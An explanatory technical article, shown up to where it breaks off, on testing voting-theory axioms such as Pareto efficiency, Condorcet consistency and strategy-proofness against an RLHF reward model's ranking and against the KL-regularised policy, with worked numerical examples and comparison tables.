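# Testing social-choice axioms on a learned reward or on the trained model's output distribution

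## What is being judged when a preference-trained model is put to a voting-theory test?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Theorists often state an axiom, a property that a good voting rule should have, such as never electing a candidate when every voter prefers the same rival. They then prove that a given rule satisfies the axiom or find a set of voter preferences for which the rule violates it. Researchers have begun to apply such axioms to language models, because the usual way of training them on human feedback also combines many people's preferences into one result.

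The usual way to train a model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns from those choices to give any response a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) criticise RLHF for pooling everybody's comparisons and largely sidestepping the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. RLHF still resolves those disagreements, but by a rule nobody chose. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every training objective of this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule over the model's possible behaviours.

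Testing which axioms the rule satisfies requires an output to apply them to. An election produces a winner or a ranking, but RLHF produces both a scoring function and a language model that samples its responses at random. The response with the highest score may not be the one the model produces most often. This can happen even in a small example worked through from the raw preferences to the finished model.

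### The pipeline at one prompt

In the voting analogy, the candidates are outputs, a finite list of complete responses to one fixed prompt, and the voters are the annotators who compare them. P(y ≻ z) is the share of annotators who prefer output y to output z.

The reward model starts from an assumption about how comparisons come about. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each output y has a reward r(y), and the chance that a comparison favours y over z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

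P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If y's reward is higher by 1, y has about a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. To fit the model, a developer chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

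That loss does not record who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean information that shapes the feedback but never reaches the reward model, and their main example is the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from customers who are mostly from rich families. Most of these customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority a little and harms poorer students a lot. The fitted model treats the poorer students' contrary choices as noise around a single shared preference.

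Developers then train the language model to increase these rewards. At a fixed prompt, the model is a probability distribution π over outputs, called a policy. Maximising expected reward alone would push all the probability onto the output with the highest reward. Developers rarely allow that, because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has seen, and a language model trained too hard to maximise reward can end up repeating itself or producing nonsense. So they add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the same model after instruction tuning and before preference training.

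The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Draw an output from the policy, work out how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference does, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's draws:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The result is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. An output that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes log 10, about 2.3, each time it is sampled. Because the average is taken over the policy's samples, the penalty is large when the policy puts a lot of probability where the reference put little. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

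With a penalty strength β, the training problem is to choose π so as to maximise

Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The meaning of β varies between sources. Lambert uses β as the weight on the penalty, as do the formulas here, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/β as the weight, so there a larger β lets the policy move further away.

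This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum over all outputs of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add to one, so π* is a genuine distribution. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes r(y) = β·[log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Now put that expression into the training objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

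β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Its probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

For any two outputs it follows that

π(y)/π(z) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)] · exp((r(y) − r(z))/β)

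After training, the odds between two outputs are their odds before training multiplied by a factor that comes from the annotators' preferences. This factor depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and we can set any single reward to zero. The formula assumes that training can adjust each output's probability freely and runs until it converges. Real models share parameters across prompts and stop training early, so they only approximate π*, some more closely than others.

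### How the reward settles a disagreement

Suppose the annotators disagree in a way that no set of rewards can reproduce. The fit has to give somewhere, and where it gives is a matter of calculus. Assume that every pair of outputs comes up equally often, that there are enough comparisons to know each share P(y ≻ z) exactly, and that the reward model can give each output any score it likes. Differentiate the loss with respect to r(y) and set the result to zero. For every output y,

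Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y ≻ z)

where both sums run over the other outputs. The left side is the total of the win rates that the fitted rewards predict for y, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. So the fit gets each output's total right even where it gets the individual contests wrong.

The right side divided by the number of opponents is the Borda score of y, the average share of annotators who prefer y to an opponent. In the corresponding voting rule, a candidate earns one point for each rival ranked below it on a ballot. Adding one half to both sides, for the comparison of y with itself, makes the left side the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every output. So y has a higher reward than z exactly when y has a higher Borda score than z.

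Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments and list several later rediscoveries. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats it as common knowledge.

The match with Borda depends on certain assumptions. A real reward model scores all prompts with one set of parameters, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the match can break when the score has to be linear in an output's features. Also, if every annotator put the same output first, raising its reward would always lower the loss, so no finite best fit would exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on the size of the rewards, and they show that the order still follows the Borda score.

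How the data is prepared can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers take a majority vote among the annotators for each pair and train only on the winner, discarding the size of the majority. The reward then ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule.

### Five annotators, three outputs

Suppose five annotators rank three outputs, a, b and c. Three annotators rank them a, b, c, from best to worst, and the other two rank them b, c, a. These rankings come from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), where the options are colours.

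In head-to-head contests, output a beats both b and c by three votes to two. This makes a the Condorcet winner, the output that wins every such contest. All five annotators prefer b to c, so c is Pareto-dominated.

On these ballots a earns 6 points, b earns 7 and c earns 2. As average win rates against the other two outputs, these are Borda scores of 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. So b is the Borda winner, although a majority prefers a to b. All five voters rank b above c, which gives b five points, and the two dissenters give it two more by ranking it above a. They rank a last, so a gets no points from them.

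The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce these preferences. To match a's two contests at 60% each, r(a) would have to exceed r(b) and r(c) by the same amount, about 0.405. Then b and c would have equal rewards and split their votes evenly, yet b wins all of them. With every pair compared equally often, the best fit, setting r(a) to zero, is

r(a) = 0, r(b) ≈ 0.305, r(c) ≈ −1.241

The predicted win rates satisfy the condition on totals. Under the fitted rewards, a has a 42.4% chance against b and a 77.6% chance against c, which add up to 1.2, just as the true rates of 60% and 60% do. The predicted rates for b are 57.6% against a and 82.4% against c, which add up to the correct 1.4. But the predictions for all three contests are wrong, and anyone who looked only at the reward model would conclude that most annotators prefer b to a, when 60% prefer a.

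If the developer had taken majority votes first, a would have won two contests, b one and c none, so a would top the reward ranking. The ranking also depends on the comparison pool. Suppose the two outputs in each comparison are drawn independently from a pool, with an output drawn against itself counting as a tie. Then b has the highest Borda score only if c makes up more than a fifth of the pool, as it does in an equal mixture of the three. In a pool with 60% a, 30% b and 10% c, however, a scores 0.54 and b 0.49. The annotators' opinions are the same in both pools, but in the second they less often see c, the bad output that makes b look good.

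Keep to the equal mixture, then, where b has the top reward, and train a policy. Suppose that before any preference training the reference model produces a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%, and let β be 1. The closed form says to multiply each of these probabilities by exp(r). For a the result is 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, for b it is 0.3 × 1.357 = 0.407, and for c it is 0.1 × 0.289 = 0.029. They sum to 1.036, and dividing by that sum gives the policy

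π(a) ≈ 0.579, π(b) ≈ 0.393, π(c) ≈ 0.028

This policy scores higher on the training objective than the obvious alternatives. It has an expected reward of 0.085 and a KL divergence of 0.050, for a score of 0.035. The unchanged reference model scores −0.033. Always answering b earns the full reward of 0.305 but has a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), about 1.204, for a score of −0.899.

### The objects one could judge

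| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| Fitted reward r | 0 | 0.305 | −1.241 |
| Reference probability π_ref | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Policy probability π, with β = 1 | 0.579 | 0.393 | 0.028 |
| Ratio π/π_ref | 0.965 | 1.310 | 0.279 |

Strictly, an axiom applies to a rule, which is the whole function from electorates to results. A single electorate can show that a rule violates an axiom, but not that the rule satisfies it. The function also needs an output, and this table lists several possible outputs.

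The most common choice is to sort the outputs by reward and treat the resulting ranking, here b, a, c, as the election result. Ge and colleagues do this, which lets them use axioms that voting theorists wrote for rankings. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, also test the reward, reasoning that RLHF aims at a function that can score any output, including outputs no annotator has seen. However, they find no clear way to translate some familiar axioms, those concerning a single winner, to a set of scores.

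Others look only at the output with the highest reward. This makes sense for a trainer with no KL penalty, which would put all the probability on that output. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this approach to prove that RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner. The five-person electorate shows the same failure, since the top output is b and the Condorcet winner is a.

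The policy itself can also be judged. Voting theorists call a probability distribution over candidates a lottery, and a rule that returns one a probabilistic social choice function. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a language model at a fixed prompt is such a function, with annotators' preferences as input and a distribution over responses as output. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, divide this process into two stages. The annotators' full rankings determine the pairwise shares P(y ≻ z), and the training method then produces a policy from those shares alone. The first stage loses information. For example, an electorate split evenly between the ranking a, b, c and its reverse has a tie in every pairwise contest, and so does one split evenly between b, a, c and its reverse. Half of the first electorate ranks a first and nobody in the second does, but a method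 that learns only from comparisons cannot treat the two differently. Kim and colleagues conclude that such a method can never reproduce random dictatorship, the rule that draws an annotator at random and returns that person's favourite.

A test meant to judge the policy can end up judging only its top output. When Kim and colleagues compare RLHF with other probabilistic rules, they use RLHF without regularisation, so its lottery always returns the Borda winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues likewise assume that the trained model gives nearly all its probability to the output with the best win rate, and they say that an RLHF-trained model would return red, their name for b. They acknowledge that with a real KL penalty the model ends up somewhere between the pretrained model and the Borda winner, and they count that as a further worry because there is no assurance that the pretrained model's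 preferences are good. That seems right, but their headline result, that RLHF returns the wrong colour, is for a model with no effective penalty. The β = 1 policy in the table returns b 39% of the time.

A fourth object is the ratio π/π_ref, which records how training changed each output's probability. By the closed form, its logarithm is r/β minus a constant, so it ranks the outputs in the same order as the reward and therefore, as Halpern and colleagues note, in the same order as the Borda score. Training multiplied b's probability by 1.31, lowered a's from 0.600 to 0.579, and cut c's to a little over a quarter of its earlier value. The ratio shows the direction in which the annotators pushed the model, but users receive draws from π, not the ratio.

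The lottery users face may also differ from π, because a deployer can sharpen or flatten the distribution by setting a sampling temperature after training. If the deployer sharpened the β = 1 policy until the model always gave its most likely output, users would get output a every time.

The reward model gives b its highest score, and the annotators' comparisons raise the odds of b over a by a factor of 1.36. But the reference model was twice as likely to write a as b, and the increase is too small to reverse that, so a comes first in the policy.

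## Which axioms can be stated for a ranking, and which need a lottery?

Voting theorists wrote most of their axioms for rules that return a winner or a ranking. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs, so an axiom must be restated before it can apply to a policy, and the same model can satisfy one reasonable restatement and violate another.

Three of the five annotators from the earlier example rank the outputs a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. The reward ranks the outputs b, a, c, and the policy with β = 1 assigns probability 0.579 to a, 0.393 to b and 0.028 to c.

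### Unanimous preferences

Ge and colleagues state the Pareto condition, one of the least controversial axioms, for rankings: if every annotator prefers output y to output z, the ranking must place y above z. Everyone here prefers b to c, and the reward ranks b first and c last, so it passes. A reward learned from any electorate would pass, provided that all pairs are compared equally often and the reward model can give each output any score. If everyone prefers b to c, an annotator who prefers c to some third output must also prefer b to it, so b does at least as well as c against every third output, and b also beats c directly. Ge and colleagues show that this guarantee no longer holds when the score must be linear in fixed features of the text.

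The usual version for lotteries is ex post efficiency, which *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) defines as giving probability zero to every Pareto-dominated alternative. The policy gives c probability 0.028, so it fails. It would fail at any positive β, because the closed form multiplies c's reference probability by a positive number. Language models give almost every string a tiny probability, so they nearly always fail this test, and failing it is little evidence of how training combined the annotators' preferences.

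Weaker versions of the axiom are more informative. Brandt and colleagues allow a dominated alternative some probability, up to a fixed cap, instead of requiring zero. The policy respects any cap above 2.8% on this electorate, but a rule satisfies the axiom only if it respects the cap on every electorate. Kim and colleagues require only that when everyone prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets at least as much probability. The policy meets this condition here, with probabilities of 0.393 and 0.028.

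A stronger version compares whole lotteries. This requires knowing when an annotator prefers one lottery to another, which her ranking only partly determines. Suppose she ranks x above y above z. She might prefer y for certain, or she might prefer a two-thirds chance of x and a one-third chance of z, depending on how close y comes to x in her view, which the ranking doesn't record.

Stochastic dominance sets such cases aside and compares two lotteries only when the strength of her preferences makes no difference. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for an annotator if, for every output x,

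Σ p(y) ≥ Σ q(y), where both sums run over the outputs y that she likes at least as much as x

Given a voter's ranking, lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if, for every alternative, p is at least as likely as q to give her something she ranks at least as high as that alternative. This is equivalent to p having at least as high an expected utility as q on every utility scale that fits her ranking, as Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) point out in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*. If she ranks x above y and y above z, the lottery with two-thirds x and one-third z is incomparable with y, but it is better than an even three-way split.

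A lottery is efficient under stochastic dominance, or SD-efficient, if no other lottery is better for some annotator and at least as good for all the rest. The policy is not SD-efficient either. Moving c's 2.8% to b, which gives 0.579 for a and 0.421 for b, would make all five annotators better off. The three who rank a, b, c would get a as often as before and never get c, their worst output. The other two would get b, their favourite, more often and a, their least favourite, as often as before.

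On this electorate every lottery that avoids c is SD-efficient, because moving probability between a and b always hurts somebody. Ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency therefore agree here. The standard case in which they disagree involves random serial dictatorship, a rule for voters who may be indifferent between options. The rule puts the voters in a random order. The first voter cuts the menu down to her favourites, the next cuts what remains down to his, and so on, with an even draw if several options survive. Brandl and colleagues apply it to four voters:

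| Voter | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Output c survives only if voter 1 goes first and voter 4 second, which has a chance of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Output d survives only if voter 2 goes first and voter 3 second, with the same chance. Outputs a and b each have a chance of 5/12. No output is Pareto-dominated, so the lottery is ex post efficient. But every voter would be better off with a lottery that gives a and b a chance of 1/2 each. For voter 3, the chance of a rises from 5/12 to 1/2, the chance of a or d stays at 1/2, and the chance of avoiding c, her worst output, rises from 11/12 to 1.

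Random serial dictatorship is SD-inefficient in this example only because some voters have ties. If all voters have strict rankings, it reduces to random dictatorship, which draws one voter and returns that voter's favourite, and Brandl and colleagues note that this rule is SD-efficient. A language model can be SD-inefficient even without ties. If voter 1's tie is broken in favour of a and voter 2's in favour of b, there is still no dominated output, and everyone still prefers an even chance of a and b to an even chance of c and d. Any policy that gives both c and d some probability is therefore SD-inefficient, which includes every policy that gives all outputs a positive probability. Random dictatorship avoids this because it never returns c or d, since neither is anybody's favourite.

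### Majorities

Ge and colleagues' majority axiom for rankings, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority of annotators on every pair of outputs, if such a ranking exists. None exists when majority preferences form a cycle, as when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In the five-person electorate, the majority ranking is a, b, c, but the reward ranks b above a, so it fails the axiom.

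The lottery version concerns only the winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) calls a rule Condorcet-consistent if it always gives the Condorcet winner probability one. The policy fails because it gives *a* probability 0.579. As with ex post efficiency, no policy of this form can satisfy this axiom while the rewards are finite and the reference model gives any other output a nonzero probability.

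Brandt and colleagues relax the axiom by requiring that a Condorcet winner always get at least some fixed probability α. One could also require that it get more probability than any other output. The policy passes that second test, and its probabilities follow the majority ranking of a, then b, then c, but the underlying reward ranks b above a. The policy passes because of the reference model. Training slightly lowered a's probability, so the policy would fail a test of whether training had moved the model towards the majority's choice.

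### Two conditions called independence

Two different requirements are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The economist Kenneth Arrow's version concerns how a rule combines people's preferences, while the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's concerns how a single chooser behaves when the set of options changes. They are easy to confuse in work on RLHF, partly because Luce's name is also often attached to the Bradley–Terry model.

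In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) restates Arrow's condition for human feedback as a requirement that people's preferences about a third output not affect how the rule orders two others. We can test this by keeping everyone's preference between a and b fixed while changing their opinions about c. Suppose two of the three annotators who rank a, b, c switch to a, c, b. Output a still beats b by three votes to two, but b's win rate against c falls from 100% to 60%, which lowers its Borda score from 0.7 to 0.5. Output a's score stays at 0.6, so a moves to the top of the reward ranking although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

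Arrow's theorem implies that something like this had to happen on some electorate. With three or more alternatives, a rule that respects unanimous preferences, satisfies Arrow's independence and always returns a transitive ranking must be a dictatorship, meaning that one person's preferences settle every comparison. A learned reward always gives a transitive ranking because it assigns each alternative a number. The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence. Mishra takes the theorem to mean that no unique voting rule would let developers run RLHF democratically. That may be right, but every other non-dictatorial ranking rule that respects unanimity also violates independence, so the theorem is not an objection to RLHF in particular.

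Luce's condition says that the odds of choosing one option over another should be the same on every menu that contains both. Luce proposed it in 1959 for people who choose with some randomness, but it also fits language models well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) draws on models of discrete choice, comparing a language model's different responses to one prompt to a person's different choices on different occasions. In one family of discrete choice models, random choice results from maximising expected reward plus an extra term, which may represent a limited capacity to process information. The KL-penalised training objective has the same form.

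A policy with fixed r and π_ref always meets Luce's condition, because the odds between y and z depend only on their rewards and reference probabilities. If a filter blocks c and makes the model draw again, output a has probability 0.596 and b has probability 0.404. The odds of a over b are then 1.47 to 1, the same as when c was available.

Any rewards, even random ones, would give the same result, so meeting Luce's condition doesn't show whether training treated the annotators well. The result also depends on holding the rewards fixed. If the developer drops c before collecting comparisons and fits the reward to a and b alone, a's reward exceeds b's by log 1.5, and the policy's odds become 3 to 1.

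It isn't clear that a language model should meet Luce's condition. Suppose that a menu contains only a and b, and that b′, a paraphrase of b with the same reward and reference probability, is then added. The odds between a and b don't change, as Luce requires, but a's probability drops from 0.596 to 0.424 only because b now has two wordings. Brandl and Brandt's cloning-consistency rules this out by requiring that a's probability not depend on the number of clones of b.

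Adding copies of an alternative can also change the reward ranking. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust to near-duplicates. Suppose the example has four equally good copies of b instead of one. Each copy's Borda score is then 0.58, because most of its comparisons are with other copies, and a wins with 0.6.

### Symmetry, and what happens when electorates merge

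Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two annotators exchange ballots. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't depend on who made a comparison, so both the reward and the policy pass. Annotators can still have unequal influence because the loss counts comparisons, so someone who labels ten times as many pairs has ten times the weight.

Neutrality requires that renaming the outputs renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else. The reward ranking meets this condition if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The policy doesn't, because the reference model gives output *a* twice the probability of output *b* before training on the annotators' preferences.

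Non-imposition requires that every output be able to win. Each output ranks first by reward for some electorate, at least when the reward model can score outputs freely. For lotteries, the strict version requires that each output get probability one for some electorate. The policy can only approach this, and does so when everyone ranks the same output first and its best-fitting reward grows without limit. A milder version would require that each output can become the most likely one. Output c starts out one-sixth as likely as a, so with β = 1 it needs a reward advantage of more than log 6, about 1.79, to overtake a, which is a predicted win rate above six in seven under the Bradley–Terry model.

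For a ranking, population consistency requires that if two groups of different people each place y above z, the merged group does too. The reward ranking passes because a merged group's Borda score is a weighted average of the two groups' scores. Brandl and Brandt's version for lotteries requires that a lottery chosen by both groups also be chosen by the union. The policy passes this as well. If two groups lead to the same policy, with the same reference model and the same β, they have the same rewards up to a constant. Since the fit reproduces each output's total win rate, they also have the same Borda scores. The merged group then has those scores too, so it leads to the same policy.

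Two groups almost never produce exactly the same policy, though, and a version about the order of the probabilities fails. Suppose that in one group of twenty annotators, 13 rank the outputs b, a, c, one ranks them b, c, a and six rank them a, b, c. In another group of twenty, 13 rank them c, b, a, six rank them c, a, b and one ranks them b, c, a. With the same reference model and β = 1, each group's policy makes b about 1.25 times as likely as a, but the policy for all forty together makes b only 0.92 times as likely as a. The reward ranks b above a in all three cases, but the size of the gap also depends on where the annotators rank c. In the merged group, the gap is too small to offset the higher probability that the reference model gives a.

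### Honest ballots

Strategy-proofness requires that no annotator can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. It is hard even to state for a reward ranking, because an annotator's ranking of outputs doesn't determine which of two rankings she would prefer as the model's reward. Dai and Fleisig consider the axiom less pressing for RLHF because there are very many alternatives and the result is a scoring rule.

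Strategyproofness has a clear meaning for a lottery. The lottery an annotator gets from an honest ballot must be at least as good for her, in the sense of stochastic dominance, as any she could get by lying.

Suppose one of the three annotators who rank a, b, c reports a, c, b instead, to hurt b, the main rival of her favourite. The refitted reward gives a and b equal scores and c a score 0.847 lower, and the policy becomes 0.636 for a, 0.318 for b and 0.045 for c. She now gets both her favourite and her worst output more often. If a is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, the lie raises her expected utility when b is worth less than about 0.76. Strategy-proofness must hold on every utility scale, so the policy fails it. A stronger KL penalty makes the gain smaller.

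Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied lottery rules, which turn voters' strict rankings into probabilities over the alternatives. He called a rule unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and duple if the result always comes from one fixed pair of alternatives. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

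If a voter swaps b and c, which are neighbours in her ranking, a strategy-proof rule must leave the probability of her favourite, a, unchanged. If the swap raised it, she would gain by swapping whenever she cared a great deal about a and hardly at all about the difference between b and c. If the swap lowered it, a voter whose honest ranking is the swapped one could gain by swapping back. Brandt and colleagues call the general property localizedness, and they restate Gibbard's finding that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is localized and never lowers an alternative's probability because a voter moved it up. The policy has the second property, because the condition on total win rates implies that moving an output up raises its reward relative to every other output. But it is not localized, since the lie about b and c raised a's probability from 0.579 to 0.636.

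Gibbard gives some simple rules that pass, and calls them unattractive. One is random dictatorship, which on the five annotators chooses a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Another draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them, which chooses a with probability 2/3, b with probability 1/3, and never c. But if there were a fourth output d that everyone ranked last, c would win whenever it was drawn with d, one time in six, although everyone prefers b to c.

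With three or more alternatives, every strategy-proof rule that is also ex post efficient, meaning that it gives zero probability to Pareto-dominated alternatives, is a mixture of dictatorships. Such a rule picks a voter according to fixed probabilities and returns that voter's favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. A duple rule can't be part of the mixture, because everyone might prefer some third alternative to both members of its pair. A unilateral rule that sometimes returns its voter's second choice can't be either, because that choice is Pareto-dominated when all voters share the same ranking.

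Uniform random dictatorship picks an annotator uniformly at random and returns their top-ranked output. Brandl and colleagues note that, for strict rankings, it is the only anonymous rule that is both ex post efficient and strategy-proof. Kim and colleagues show that a method trained only on pairwise shares can't reproduce random dictatorship. So with three or more outputs, no such method can be anonymous, ex post efficient and strategy-proof at once, whether it fits a reward first or trains the policy directly.

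Brandt and colleagues prove that the closer a strategy-proof rule comes to ex post efficiency, the closer it has to be to a random dictatorship, so allowing a little inefficiency doesn't help much. They also show that with m alternatives and at least three voters, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of more than 2/m. With three outputs the limit is 2/3, which can be achieved by drawing a random pair and voting between them. A language model can write so many different responses that the limit is practically zero.

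Random dictatorship can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would, a serious defect that stochastic dominance doesn't detect. Suppose two annotators disagree completely about x and y, but both like a compromise m almost as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship gives x or y, each half the time, and never m. If each annotator values their favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.9 and the other's favourite at 0, each gets an expected utility of 0.5 from random dictatorship and would get 0.9 from m. Gibbard proves that any strategy-proof rule that never leaves everyone worse off in this way, judged by their actual utilities, must be a dictatorship with the same dictator every time.

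Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters are never indifferent, but real annotators often are. Allowing ties adds some strategy-proof rules, but Gibbard observes that each of them matches one of his mixtures whenever no voter is indifferent.

### Shares of the electorate

Some conditions only make sense for probabilities. Kim and colleagues' population-proportional alignment requires the probability of each output to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of annotators who rank it first, which can't be checked on a ranking because a ranking assigns no probabilities. Of the five annotators, 60% rank a first and 40% rank b first. The policy's probabilities for a and b are 0.965 and 0.982 of those shares, which is close to exact proportionality. Much of that is luck, since the reference model already produced a 60% of the time.

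Kim and colleagues motivate proportionality with two groups of almost equal size that want opposite outputs. RLHF without a penalty always produces the output the slightly larger group wants, so the result flips if a few people change sides. They prove that this version of RLHF violates proportionality no matter how small the required fraction is.

### The conditions together

The verdicts in the table are for the idealised fit, with every pair compared equally often and β = 1.

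| Condition | Form for a ranking | Reward ranking | Form for a lottery | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | A unanimously preferred output ranks higher | Meets | A dominated output gets probability zero | Fails: c gets 0.028 |
| SD-efficiency | None | – | No other lottery is better for some and at least as good for all | Fails |
| Majority | Ranking agrees with the majority on every pair | Fails | Condorcet winner gets probability one | Fails, but a is the most likely output |
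| Arrow's independence | Order of two outputs depends only on votes between them | Fails | Nearest relative is localizedness | Fails |
| Luce's independence | None | – | Odds between two outputs are the same on every menu | Meets, if r is fixed |
| Cloning | Copies of one output don't change its order against others | Fails | Copies of one output don't change the others' probabilities | Fails |
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots changes nothing | Meets | Same | Meets |
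| Neutrality | Renaming outputs only renames the result | Meets | Same | Fails |
| Non-imposition | Every output can come first | Meets | Every output can get probability one | Only as a limit |
| Population consistency | Two groups' shared order survives a merger | Meets | Two groups' shared lottery survives a merger | Meets |
| Strategy-proofness | No settled form | – | Lying never gives a better lottery | Fails |
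| Proportionality | None | – | Each output gets a fixed fraction of its first-choice share | Meets on this electorate |

### The case for each level

There are good reasons to test axioms on the reward ranking, as Ge and colleagues do. Fitting the reward is the step that combines the annotators' conflicting opinions. Later steps add the reference model and the penalty strength, which the annotators had no part in. If a policy fails an axiom, any of these steps could be the cause, whereas a failure in the reward can only come from the comparisons or the way the developer fitted them. One reward model can also train several policies or score responses from an unrelated model, and a flaw in it will affect all of them. Once someone has shown that the fit follows the Borda count, everything voting theorists know about Borda also applies to the reward ranking.

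But sorting outputs by reward discards the size of the gaps between rewards, which the policy depends on. Multiplying every reward in the example by ten leaves the ranking b, a, c and every verdict in the reward column unchanged, while b's probability in the policy rises from 39% to 91%.

Dai and Fleisig keep the gaps between scores by writing axioms for the scores themselves. Their unanimity condition says that if every annotator prefers one output to another by more than a margin ε, the learned scores must also differ by more than ε. This requires a number for the strength of each annotator's preference, which pairwise choices don't directly supply. Their Condorcet condition is quite far from what voting theorists mean by a Condorcet winner, because it averages the strength of preference across annotators, so a small group with strong preferences can outweigh a mild majority.

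The main argument for judging the policy is that users receive its outputs and never see the reward. Kim and colleagues take this approach. Halpern and colleagues argue for it in their 2026 survey, saying that the reward matters only insofar as training on it produces a well-aligned policy, and that a reward with good aggregation properties need not induce a policy that shares them. In the same survey, however, they state unanimity and robustness to clones as conditions on the reward. SD-efficiency, proportionality and strategy-proofness are conditions on the policy, and people might reasonably care about them even if the reward ranking were perfect.

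Axioms are hard to test on a policy because nobody can list the probabilities of all the responses a language model might give. The strict versions of the axioms, which require probabilities of exactly zero or one, also fail for almost any model. A useful test therefore needs a tolerance, such as a maximum probability for dominated outputs or a minimum probability for Condorcet winners, and the tester has to choose its value.

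## Does a reward that passes an axiom produce a policy that passes it?

Nearly all the published proofs about RLHF and voting axioms concern the reward. Their results depend on how freely the reward model can score outputs and on how annotators label the comparisons. Under the idealised fit, where each output can have any score and annotators compare every pair equally often, the reward always ranks one output above another if everyone prefers it. But the reward can rank another output above the Condorcet winner, as it ranks b above a in the five-person electorate.

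### Rewards that have to generalise

A real reward model cannot store a separate score for each response, because it must also score responses that nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues study a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's numerical features, with the same weights for every response. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can reverse a unanimous preference. It can also contradict the majority's ranking even when some choice of weights would reproduce that ranking.

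Their counterexample has six outputs, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that four are enough. Suppose each output has two features, and 60% of annotators give them weights of 1 and 3, while the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Output | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.502 |
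| v | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.315 |
| w | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.0012 |

The two groups disagree about every pair except w and w′, and everyone prefers w′ to w. The Bradley–Terry fit assigns the features weights of about 0.187 and 0.129 and scores w′ slightly below w.

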